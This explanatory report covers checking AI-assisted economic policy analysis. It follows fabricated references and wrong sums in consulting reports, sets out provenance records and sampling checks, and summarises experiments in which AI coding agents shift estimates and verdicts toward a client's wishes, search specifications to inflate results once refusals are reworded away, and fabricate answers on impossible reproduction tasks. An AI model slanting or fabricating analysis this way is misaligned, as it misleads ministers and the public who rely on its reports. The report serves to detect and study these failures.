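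On 7 July the university announced that Roberts was temporarily withdrawing the paper and that UHERO was reviewing its publication standards (*Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future*, 2026). Roberts checked the rest of the paper and found that he had also treated projected solar prices on the US mainland as actual prices and overstated the cost of the gas project. Civil Beat reports that he acknowledged that some of the errors had strengthened the case against gas.

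Roberts still expects the main conclusion to stand, according to Harriman-Pote, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. The Hawaii State Energy Office's *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report, Hawaiʻi's Electricity Future* (2026) notes that the paper put the total cost of the power system from 2027 to 2050 at about $24.7 billion, rising to $28.0 billion if solar and batteries cost 50% more than assumed and to $28.8 billion if they cost 70% more. The midpoint of current solar prices is 22 cents, 120% above the 2018 price of 10 cents. If the baseline used the old prices, the true cost is outside the range the paper tested. The office is part of the government that wants the gas plant, and it writes only that the paper "appears to rely, at least in part," on the old prices. A higher total would not by itself make gas the cheaper option, but only rerunning the model with current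 prices could show which option is cheaper.

A serious error had already occurred in the same dispute, though nobody has attributed it to AI. According to Big Island Now, a study for the state energy office left the cost of the gas out of key calculations, so its savings estimates treated the fuel as free. An outside researcher found the mistake in the spreadsheet. In a March letter, the Hawaii State Energy Office (2026) acknowledged the error and promised to remove the affected scenario, but maintained that the study's conclusions would not materially change. The Natural Energy Institute disagreed and found that the results could not show whether gas would save customers money.

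### Deloitte's report for Western Australia

Western Australia paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth. On 12 October, Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026) reported the analysis's main message, that a merger could repay its cost many times over. Four days later, Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) quoted critics who attacked the analysis's assumptions, its "nice round numbers" and reference errors that looked AI-generated.

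Stanciuc's *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (2026) says the false references first became public in a Reddit post. Deloitte had disclosed in the report that its staff used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading. It called the errors minor, and the government told it to fix and reissue the report. Journalists at Guardian Australia then added up figures in the appendix and found wrong totals. In one case, two costs of a merger between two of the universities came to A$659 million, but the report gave A$399 million. Nobody has shown that AI caused the wrong sums. The government asked for a quick refund in late October and suspended Deloitte from working for it a month later, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

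The government says it was told that the errors do not change the modelling or the findings. That could be true if the wrong total appears only in the printed appendix and the model used the right one. If the model also used the wrong total, the findings could be far off. A project that seemed to return 16 times its cost would return less than 10 times if the cost were A$659 million instead of A$399 million. Anyone with the spreadsheet could check this in minutes, which is a good reason to demand it along with the report.

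Other consulting reports have had similar problems:

- In 2025 a Sydney academic, Chris Rudge, found nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment in a Deloitte report for Australia's employment department. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, according to Fortune (2025), and maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings, according to BusinessNow.mt.
- A Deloitte report on health care for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, as Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes.

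In the Hawaiian and Australian cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. A briefing that goes only to a minister has no outside readers, so the cases reported in newspapers are weak evidence of how common these errors are in internal papers.

The people responsible also often said that the conclusions still held. They had an interest in saying so, and they may have been right, but this defence is awkward when references were invented. If a firm can remove a dozen sources without changing a finding, those sources were not supporting it, and the client still has to ask what evidence was.

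### Taking numbers from a database

The IMF's StatGPT system gets figures from an official database instead of from the model. The model translates a request into a query, and the database returns the published figure. For the tax credit, an economist might ask for last year's investment in machinery. The model picks a dataset and fills in the country, type of asset, price basis, unit and year. Ordinary software sends the query to the statistical office and inserts the returned value into a marked slot in the draft. The model writes the sentence around the slot and never retypes the number. If the series does not exist, the query fails and leaves the slot empty, which a reviewer is far more likely to notice than a wrong figure.

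Tebrake and colleagues write that this approach retrieves the exact published figures "every time", but the model can still choose the wrong series. A query for debt could return 123.256 or 97.594, and both are exact. For a simple request about growth and inflation in the G7, Tebrake's slides list 20 possible suppliers and a dozen measures it could refer to, including the GDP deflator, which covers everything a country produces, and two versions of the consumer price index. *StatGPT* therefore also calls for better metadata, the descriptions that accompany a series, so that a person can more easily check the model's choice.

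The words around the slot can also be wrong. The software may insert 2.1% correctly into a sentence that describes a rise as a fall, or that leaves out the words "after inflation".

A *provenance record* is a log that ties each figure in a paper to its source, date, vintage and calculation. For the invented €103.4 billion it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure as printed | €103.4 billion, page 1 |
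| Definition | Business investment in machinery and equipment, 2025, at current prices |
| Source | National statistical office, quarterly investment table, with the series code |
| Vintage | Release of 27 November 2026 |
| Retrieval | 1 December 2026, with the full text of the query |
| Calculation | Sum of four quarters, with the name of the script |
| Checked by | Name of the economist who confirmed that the series fits the question |

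Software should write every line except the last when it runs the query, because a language model that fills in the record afterwards can invent an entry as easily as a figure. The vintage line deals with the blending that Crane and colleagues found, because a checker can compare the figure with one release and expect an exact match.

### Rerunning the work and opening the sources

Staff or an agent calculated many of the figures in an economic paper, so those figures are not in any database. To check them, someone reruns the code from the stored data, on a computer that holds none of the earlier results, and compares every output with the draft. A rerun exposes a coefficient from a regression the agent never ran, including one it invented to satisfy a slanted brief. It would also expose a total of A$399 million where the parts add up to A$659 million.

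Rerunning an analysis repeats any mistake in its method. A rerun of the Hawaiian gas spreadsheet, for example, would again have treated the fuel as free. To catch such a mistake, a colleague has to read the formulas or, better, independently build a rough version of the model. For the tax credit, building one takes a few minutes because the model fits on one line.

Checking a cited study takes two steps, and people often stop after the first. The checker first searches for the study by title in a library catalogue or on the journal's website, because a search for the author alone would have turned up real people in the Canadian case. Then the checker opens the study and compares its findings with the draft's claims. A study may contain the number 0.45, but that number may cover 20 years of revenue when the brief allows five, or come from the most optimistic of several estimates. It helps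 if the record includes the page and the exact sentence that supports the claim.

AI systems can do much of this checking if they open the source. A second model that judges a figure only from its training may make the same error as the first, because both learned from similar text.

Late changes need the same treatment. Roberts's invented data entered the paper through the correction, after the utility's complaint had drawn attention to that number. Corrections are usually short and urgent, and everyone involved wants to be finished. Similarly, if someone in a ministry changes a figure the evening before the minister's meeting, that figure should get a new provenance record and a new check before the paper goes out.

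### How many figures to check

Software can compare every number in a draft with the database. A person has to judge whether the draft uses the right data series and whether a study supports a claim. This takes time, so offices usually check a sample, and small samples miss more errors than most people expect.

Suppose a paper has 200 figures and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer picks 30 at random and checks them perfectly. The reviewer misses every error if all 10 wrong figures are among the 170 that nobody checked. The chance that one particular wrong figure is among them is 170/200. Given that, the chance for another is 169/199, and so on:

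(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19.

If a paper contains ten errors, a careful check of 30 figures has a 19% chance of finding none of them. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the reviewer must check 51 figures, because checking 50 still leaves a 5.2% chance of missing all ten.

If the reviewer checks 30 of the paper's 200 figures and all are correct, the paper could easily still contain errors. Even if 17 of the 200 were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss all of them more than 5% of the time. If the reviewer does find an error, correcting that one figure and approving the paper would be a mistake, because the paper probably contains others.

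The reviewer should choose the sample at random, since people tend to pick figures that look odd and miss errors that look plausible. Checking definitions by series rather than by figure saves time. If the 200 figures come from 15 series, the reviewer can find every use of a wrong series by reading 15 descriptions.

Sampling fails when the conclusion depends on one figure, as it did on the price of solar power in Hawaii. A random check of 51 figures out of 200 has only about a 26% chance of including any particular one. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to check 190, so it is simpler to pick out the important figures and check all of them.

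Staff can find the figures that a conclusion depends on by changing each input by a small, believable amount and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a 10% credit applies to €100 billion of investment that firms would have made anyway and €30 billion of extra investment, so it costs €13 billion. If *r*, the revenue from each euro of extra investment, is 0.40, the extra investment brings in €12 billion and the credit does not pay for itself. If *r* is 0.45, it brings in €13.5 billion and the credit does. Raising the existing investment from €100 billion to €103 billion adds only €0.3 billion to the cost and changes neither result. A spot check is therefore enough for the existing investment figure. For *r*, someone has to open the study, confirm the number and its definition, and redo the calculation, because a reader is unlikely to notice 0.45 in place of 0.40.

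## Testing whether the conclusion follows the client's wishes

A paper on the investment tax credit can pass every check on its figures and still lean towards the answer the minister hopes for. A reader can't detect this from one draft without a draft from a neutral brief to compare it with. Testing for sycophancy therefore requires generating many drafts from a neutral brief and measuring how the original differs from them.

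### How training on approval rewards agreement

After a language model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

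The reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including their biases. Suppose that people who see two equally accurate answers pick the one that agrees with them 60% of the time. In a standard reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, so agreement adds ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4, to an answer's score. An agreeable answer can then outscore a slightly more accurate one, even though nobody asked for flattery. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and traces through them the same explanation, that a model trained on approval learns to give answers that win approval, which are not always the accurate ones.

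Developers can't simply train a model to ignore what users want, because a model has to infer what they want in order to help them. When asked for "a note for Thursday's meeting", it should infer that the minister needs one page. The phrase "we hope to announce the credit in the spring" also shows what the minister wants, but it has no bearing on how firms respond to tax credits.

Of the 70 papers, 44 examined models that openly gave in to a user's factual or logical error. Only 16 examined models that favoured a user's leaning on a contestable question through selective evidence, framing or omission, which is probably how a tax paper would be slanted. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

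### Method, estimate and verdict

A client's preference can affect the method, the estimate or the verdict. The tax credit shows the difference. With the symbols used earlier, the share of its cost that the credit recovers is

(*r* × Δ*I*) ÷ (*c* × (*I* + Δ*I*)).

The earlier 10% credit, with €100 billion of existing investment and *r* = 0.30, recovers 32% of its cost if it causes €12 billion of extra investment and 44% if it causes €17 billion.

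An agent can slant its method toward the client's preference by choosing a comparison group of unusually weak firms, which produces an estimate of €17 billion. It can also try several reasonable groups and present the highest result as the main one. Or it can report 32% but slant the verdict by writing above it that the credit "largely finances itself". A reviewer needs the code to detect a slanted method, the full list of results to detect a selected estimate, and a rule fixed in advance to detect a slanted verdict.

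### An experiment with a known answer

With real data nobody knows the true effect, so when an AI's answer changes between two briefs, we can't tell which answer is closer to the truth. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated prices for 50 hospitals over five years, with a merger that affected 18 of them. The merger raised prices at those 18 by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The average effect across all six departments was about 4.2% by the end of the period. The increases built up over months, and the data contained seasonal swings, random shocks and gaps, so a plain before-and-after comparison would mislead. A competent analysis that averaged all departments and the whole period after the merger would find an effect of about 2%, which has the right sign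 but is too small.

Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI wrote their own code to analyse the data. The neutral brief began, "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." In one slanted brief the client wanted to show that they do, and in another that they do not. Ten models ran 30 times under each brief, and the four Google models ran 15 times because they cost more. Allen and Peterson then relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue and repeated all the runs, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

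They removed the names of the model and the brief from each response and had GPT-5.2 extract the conclusions. A research assistant coded 46 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 about statistical significance in 94.7% of cases.

Accuracy was the distance between a model's estimates under the neutral brief and the true effects. To measure how far a model gave way, they calculated for each department

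compliance = (*N* − *P*) ÷ *N*,

where *N* is the model's average estimate under the neutral brief and *P* its average under the brief that wanted no price rise. (They added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the estimate falls from 2% to 0.5%, compliance is 0.75. A compliance of 0 means that the slanted brief made no difference, and 1 means that the effect disappeared.

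The models that were most accurate under the neutral brief were often the ones whose estimates shifted most when the client wanted a particular result. When the client wanted no price rise, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most capable models at the time, gave much lower estimates. When the client wanted a price rise, the best models generally gave higher ones. Newer models tended to be more accurate but also more easily swayed by the client's wishes. The retail version produced similar results.

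Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find a larger number of defensible ways to analyse the same data and is better at inferring which result the user would welcome. Having more methods to choose from makes it easier to pick one that gives that result. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and fourteen models from four companies are a small sample for a general law about capability.

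The compliance measure is also unreliable in the three departments with no true effect, because an accurate model's *N* is close to zero there and trivial changes can produce very large ratios. For example, a move from 0.1% to −0.1% gives a compliance of 2. The finding doesn't depend on this ratio alone, because the models' overall estimates moved too.

More seriously, Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. Suppose a model estimates a 2% rise in all 30 neutral runs and all 30 slanted runs, but in half of the slanted runs it calls the rise indistinguishable from zero and concludes that there was no effect. The recorded average for the slanted runs would be 1% instead of 2%, although the regressions gave the same results. Some of the measured change in estimates may therefore have been a change in the conclusions the model drew from them.

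That was probably not the whole explanation, because the methods changed as well. Models were generally most likely to use fixed effects under the neutral brief. This standard technique here means comparing each hospital with itself over time. Very few runs allowed for the gradual build-up of the price increases, and those that did came disproportionately from leading models under the brief slanted towards a price rise. Allowing for the build-up was correct, and it also gave a larger estimate. A slanted brief can occasionally lead to a better method, so a gap between the answers under two briefs is a reason to examine the choices behind them, but it doesn't prove that the slanted answer is worse.

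### Stable estimates, movable verdicts

In other experiments, pressure moved the estimates very little. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. They varied how they framed the research and how hard they pressed for a significant result. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompting and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. When some rewordings overcame the refusals, the agents searched through specifications and inflated the results more where the study design left more room for choice.

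In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) distinguished the agents' estimates from their verdicts. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, the newest models in any of these experiments. Each agent tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed.

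In one version, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support. This had almost no effect. Both agents' average estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs that favoured the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of Claude Code's 20 and from 3 to 4 of Codex's, which could easily be chance. The human teams' estimates varied more with their views. Teams that favoured tougher immigration policy had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

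Another version told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error, but its supportive verdicts rose from 2 out of 20 runs to 18. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules, which state in the plan what result would count as support. Eleven of its 20 plans contained such a rule under the standard prompt, and eight did under the instruction to select. But their counts show that a written rule gave little protection. None of the eleven runs with a rule ended in support under the standard prompt, but at least six of the eight did under the instruction to select, where only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a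 rule from the plan. A ministry therefore shouldn't leave the agent to apply the rule. An official can do it, or a few lines of fixed code can compare the estimate with the threshold and insert the matching sentence.

### When the analysis cannot be done

Pressure can also lead an AI system to report a number when it should report none. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Ten of the results could not be reproduced because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to report that. Given only the available files, both agents did so every time.

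The researchers then gave the agents the published papers and told them to favour analyses that matched the reported results. On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code was right 70% of the time and Codex 60%. In the other cases they fabricated answers, drawing on numbers in the papers. An average score would have hidden this problem, because accuracy over all 221 tasks rose from 93% to 94% for Claude Code and from 62% to 74% for Codex. Codex gave up far less often under pressure, which helped on tasks that had an answer.

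The instruction was only part of the cause. When the agents had the published papers but no instruction to match them, Claude Code was right on 63% of the impossible tasks and Codex on 90%. Having the expected answer available was enough to explain Claude Code's whole drop, but the instruction seems to have mattered more for Codex. These percentages are rough, since they come from only ten tasks in three rounds. Still, the result matters for any ministry that puts background papers in the agent's folder. If those papers include an industry group's claim that the credit recovers 90% of its cost, and the tax file is missing, the agent may return a figure close to 90%.

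### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. Allen and Peterson recorded only the main estimate in each response. The immigration study recorded every estimate the agents produced, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code. An agent can produce the same set of estimates under two briefs but put a different one in each summary. A minister sees only the summary, so a stable set of estimates doesn't guarantee that what the minister reads is unaffected by the client's wishes.

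The strength of the pressure also differed. A prompt can state a belief, express a wish for a result, or instruct the agent to select favourable results. An agent that follows an instruction to select is acting partly as a lawyer does for a client. This is acceptable if the paper is labelled as advocacy, but it is a serious failure if the minister receives it as analysis.

Whether an instruction changes the conclusion also depends on the data. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four sets of results, each with four different instructions, and had a second model score the 480 reports against the correct interpretation. When the data showed a real effect, an instruction to be brutally critical led to a wrong conclusion in 29 of 30 reports. When the summary made it clear that another factor explained the apparent effect, none of the 120 reports reached a wrong conclusion under any instruction,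 though many changed in tone.

One result went against the client's wishes. When a study was too small to settle the question, all 30 reports written under an instruction to look for positive signs were wrong. Most stated too confidently that there was no effect. A test that measures only movement towards the client's preferred conclusion would miss this error.

Researchers could settle the matter by running the same agents on data with a known effect, under several levels of pressure, and recording the methods, all the estimates, the headline estimate and the verdict separately. No one appears to have published such an experiment, or repeated the existing ones on models released in the second half of 2026. The percentages above are therefore a guide to what can go wrong, but may not describe any system a ministry would buy today.

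### What slanted advice does to the reader

Even if a system is sycophantic, its advice might not make decisions worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults in March 2026. Participants faced decisions such as how to invest money, how to forecast a company's earnings and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. After stating which way they were leaning, some decided alone, while others talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o before deciding.

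The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments. Yet the conversations drew people away from their first leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% had expected the gap to widen.

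When researchers told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward, the 29-point difference grew to 59 points and the benefit shrank. Even then, people's choices were no further apart than without any chat. Sycophancy harmed the advice, but the useful information in the conversation outweighed the harm.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is good evidence against the idea that a sycophantic adviser is necessarily worse than none. But a ministry can get a neutral paper instead of a slanted one. Suppose the minister believes that the credit will recover its whole cost. A neutral paper estimates that it will recover 32%, and a slanted one gives 44%. Both would make the minister's view more realistic, so the slanted paper is helpful by the experiment's standard. It still overstates the recovery by 12 percentage points, and a parliament that reads it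 later can't correct for the minister's preference without knowing about it.

The results may also depend on the subject. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng et al. (2026) studied people's real conflicts with others. Conversations with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were right and keener to keep using the model. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study compared this AI with one instructed to be the opposite of sycophantic, so it doesn't show what people would have thought without any AI. In their own experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. It is therefore still disputed whether developers have a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

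### Running the test

A ministry can test its drafting system on the kinds of questions it asks, and general measures of sycophancy are a poor substitute. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates are weak evidence about tax analysis. A model's general credulity also doesn't seem to predict whether it will give in to the user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.16 between the two, but the sample was just six older models, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected.

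The test has six steps.

1. Fix the data, the estimand, the horizon and the tools, and write down the smallest shift that would matter to the decision.
2. Write a neutral brief, a brief that wants the credit to pay for itself, and a brief that wants it to fail. Change only the words that express the wish. Write a second neutral brief in different words as a control.
3. Run each brief at least 30 times. Start every run in a new session with no memory of the others, and keep the model version and settings the same.
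4. Save the code, every estimate and the final text of each run.
5. Remove the brief and any trace of it from the outputs, shuffle them, and have someone who doesn't know which brief produced which output record the method, the headline estimate and the verdict. If a model does the recording, a person should check a random sample.
6. Compare methods, estimates and verdicts separately. Keep a verdict of "no effect" apart from an estimate of zero, and count the runs that gave no answer.

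One brief is slanted against the tax credit because some clients, such as officials who guard the budget, may hope to hear that it wastes money. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the hostile instruction was the one that led the model to cast doubt on a real effect. Comparing the two neutral briefs shows how much the results vary with wording alone. If they differ by 8 points, a 10-point gap between a neutral and a slanted brief is weak evidence of sycophancy.

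Blind recording is hard because a slanted draft may contain a phrase, such as "the case for the credit is strong", that reveals the brief. It helps to record the numbers from the tables before reading the prose.

The test measures only stability, so a system that is consistently wrong can pass it. Staff can also check accuracy by creating artificial tax records with a known response to the credit, as Allen and Peterson did. An economist can write such a simulation in a day or so and reuse it for every new model, as long as the agent can't access it.

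### The tax credit example

Suppose the ministry runs the neutral brief and the brief in favour of the credit 30 times each, with these invented results:

| | Neutral brief | Slanted brief | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of cost recovered | 32% | 44% | 12 points |
| Standard deviation across runs | 12 points | 12 points | none |
| Drafts concluding that the credit pays for itself | 2 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 40 points |

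The standard error shows how much the 12-point shift could vary by chance if someone repeated the whole test:

√(12² ÷ 30 + 12² ÷ 30) ≈ 3.1 points.

The shift is almost four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. The shift is 12 ÷ 32, or 37.5%, of the neutral estimate. This calculation uses the compliance formula with the sign reversed, because the client here wants a higher number.

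With only five runs per brief, the standard error would be 7.6 points, and the same 12-point shift could be due to chance. Small tests also make it too easy to declare a system safe. Even with 30 runs per brief, a measured shift of zero would have a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction. A ministry that cares about shifts of 5 points needs about 45 runs per brief just to reduce the margin to that size. More runs reduce the error from random variation between runs, but not errors in the tax data or the effects of the particular wording used.

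The verdicts are worse than the estimates. The estimates in the 30 slanted runs average 44%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so at most one can have reached the 100% needed for the credit to pay for itself. At least 13 of the 14 favourable drafts therefore contradict their own numbers. A reviewer who looked only at the estimates would report a moderate bias and miss that nearly half of the drafts gave the minister a false verdict.

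Staff should then find out where the 12 points came from. If the slanted runs mostly used a different comparison group, an economist can decide which group is right and use it in the brief. If all the runs tried the same groups and the slanted ones reported the highest result, the remedy is to choose the main specification in advance and require every draft to show the full set of results.

### Remedies

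Removing the client's preference before the model sees it is the simplest remedy and has the best support. In Balani and Panda's experiment, one of 120 reports under the neutral instruction reached a wrong conclusion, compared with 31 under the instruction to find positive signs and 52 under the hostile one. An analyst can rewrite the request from the minister's office as a neutral brief, send only that version to the agent, and keep the original on file. The analyst also has to keep draft speeches, press releases and earlier conversations from the agent, and withhold other people's estimates unless the method needs them. This remedy fails if the minister's office can use the system directly, or can keep requesting drafts until it gets one it likes. A log of all requests and drafts makes repeated attempts visible.

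Even after the stated preference is removed, a model may still infer which answer would be welcome from the ministry's name or from the fact that someone proposed the credit at all. The next section covers experiments with assigned personas, which are relevant to this problem.

Another approach is to have one agent argue that the credit pays for itself and another argue that it doesn't. Allen and Peterson recommend running supportive, hostile and neutral versions of a question to see whether the conclusion holds. This works well as a diagnosis and can bring up arguments that a single draft would leave out. Averaging the two answers is a bad idea, because there is no reason to expect their biases to cancel. On Balani and Panda's data with a real effect, the supportive instruction led to a wrong conclusion in only one of 30 reports, while the hostile one nearly always did, so an average would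 have been far too sceptical. Someone still has to decide which side's choices are right where the two differ.

Telling the model to resist pressure is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. In one set of results in *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a model's accuracy fell from 77% to 62.5% on average after a user challenged its answers seven times. With a direct instruction to resist, it fell to 64.6%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 48 questions, which would make the average gain about one question, and the instruction lowered accuracy under one of the four kinds of pressure. Models from early 2025 are long out of date, and newer ones follow instructions better.

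Balani and Panda also tried an instruction that demanded a completely honest and objective assessment. Four of the 120 reports written under it were wrong, no better than under the plain neutral instruction. However, they never combined it with a slanted request, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would protect a draft when the prompt also includes the client's wish. A ministry can easily check this by adding the instruction to its slanted brief and rerunning the test.

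Changes in training could reduce sycophancy more thoroughly because they act on its cause. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2023 that reduced sycophancy by training models further on artificial examples, but they warn that fixing one form may leave others unchanged. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, yet the model still showed a good deal of it on a benchmark of open-ended personal advice. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a test of whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic in the personal advice test.

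It isn't clear whether models are improving on their own. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy, while Allen and Peterson found that newer models were easier to push towards a different result. The first study counted arguments in a conversation and the second measured changes in a statistical result, so they may both be right. Allen and Peterson propose that developers train models directly to keep their conclusions stable under pressure. A ministry that buys a commercial model can't do that, but it can use the test when choosing a model and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

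## Bringing hidden assumptions into view

A draft can come from a neutral brief, with every figure traced to its source, and still depend on choices that its reader never sees. A person or an AI agent decided which firms to include, what to hold constant and how the rest of the economy would react, and the minister's page has room for almost none of this. A *specification* is one full set of such choices, covering the data, sample, variables, controls and statistical model. A single policy question can have thousands of defensible specifications.

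### One number behind the headline

Suppose the investment tax credit costs the treasury €10 billion. The *fiscal multiplier* is the extra output that the economy produces for each euro the policy costs. If 35% of extra output comes back as tax, then

share of cost recovered = multiplier × 0.35.

With a multiplier of 0.6, the credit adds €6 billion to output and the state recovers €2.1 billion. With a multiplier of 1.4, it adds €14 billion and the state recovers €4.9 billion. The credit pays for itself only if the multiplier is above 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9.

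Two drafts can therefore use the same tax data and make no mistakes, yet one can report that the credit recovers a fifth of its cost and the other that it recovers half. If neither draft gives its multiplier, the minister can't tell why they differ. A reviewer can calculate the multiplier by dividing the recovered share by 0.35. For example, a draft that reports 90% has used a multiplier of about 2.6, even if it never mentions one.

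The multiplier also contains assumptions. For this credit, it is the extra investment firms make per euro of credit (their behavioural response) multiplied by the extra output per euro of that investment. In the earlier example, a credit costing €11.2 billion led to €12 billion of extra investment, or €1.07 per euro. Each euro of that investment brought in €0.30 of tax, which implies €0.86 of output at a tax share of 35%. The multiplier was therefore 1.07 × 0.86, or about 0.92, and the credit recovered 32% of its cost.

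Other choices affect the result less visibly:

- **Sample.** If the tax file contains only firms that still exist, it omits those that claimed an earlier credit and then failed, so the credit looks more effective than it was.
- **Controls**, the characteristics that the analysis holds constant. Leaving out firms' earlier growth flatters the credit, while controlling for something that the credit itself changed, such as later staff numbers, removes part of the real effect.
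- **Comparison case.** A credit looks better next to no policy than next to another use of the same money.
- **Policy path.** A temporary credit may only lead firms to buy next year's machines this year. The central bank may also raise interest rates in response to the extra spending.

Published research often leaves such choices out. Gao and Xiao had agents reassess ten empirical studies from a leading management journal by running 1,755 specifications on the studies' own data. The direction of the published effects mostly held, but their statistical significance often did not. The papers largely omitted the choices that could most easily overturn their conclusions. Five of the ten contained a claim of robustness that their own data did not support. One study selected its sample using a variable that the policy under study could have changed.

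### Which assumptions belong to the client

Some assumptions are decisions that a client can make without getting any fact wrong. A minister who wants to count ten years of revenue instead of five is asking a different question. Changing the alternative use of the money, the length of the credit, or how much lost revenue a new job is worth also changes the question.

The multiplier is different because a minister who prefers a multiplier of 3 can be wrong. Evidence should settle the multiplier, the behavioural response and the tax share as far as possible. A client's preferred figure can still appear if it is labelled as a premise.

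Evidence often supports a range of estimates. For example, two groups of firms may be equally good comparisons but give estimates that differ by half. The paper should then report both results, and neither the client nor the agent should quietly pick one. Assumptions about other institutions' behaviour, such as the path of interest rates, are best taken from a published forecast that the ministry already uses.

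### Agents with opposed beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested how far a belief can steer these choices. They picked four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare programmes, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave agents the same data and one of two opposing beliefs. One prompt described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for redistribution. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result.

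Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked through ten rounds. In each round it ran ten specifications, looked at the results and planned the next ten. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 specifications to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports, at about 15 minutes and $1.68 per agent.

On the immigration question, the agents could be compared with people, because 42 human research teams with a stated view on immigration had analysed the same survey. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' averages differed by 0.020, 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries, so that no real relation was left, a gap of 0.008 remained. Specifying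 the exact quantity to estimate in advance did not remove the gap either, so doing this in a brief gives only partial protection.

The agents' beliefs affected both their search and their final choice. In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened in later rounds because the agents reacted differently to what they saw. Two of them found a similar small negative estimate in a simple regression. The agent opposed to immigration recorded it as consistent evidence. The agent in favour wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the comparison, and added controls. Counting the immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while counting yearly arrivals tended to give positive ones. The agents in favour of immigration used arrivals more often. When picking one specification to report, agents on both sides chose results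 closer to their assigned belief than the average of their last round.

Reviewers found nothing wrong with most of the reports. GPT-5.4, acting as an independent reviewer, passed 137 of the 160 (86%). For a sample of 40, three people with PhD-level training in statistics judged each report, and the majority passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, so the 78% is a rough figure. They saw a summary of the chosen specification but none of the other 99, so they could not tell why the agent had chosen it.

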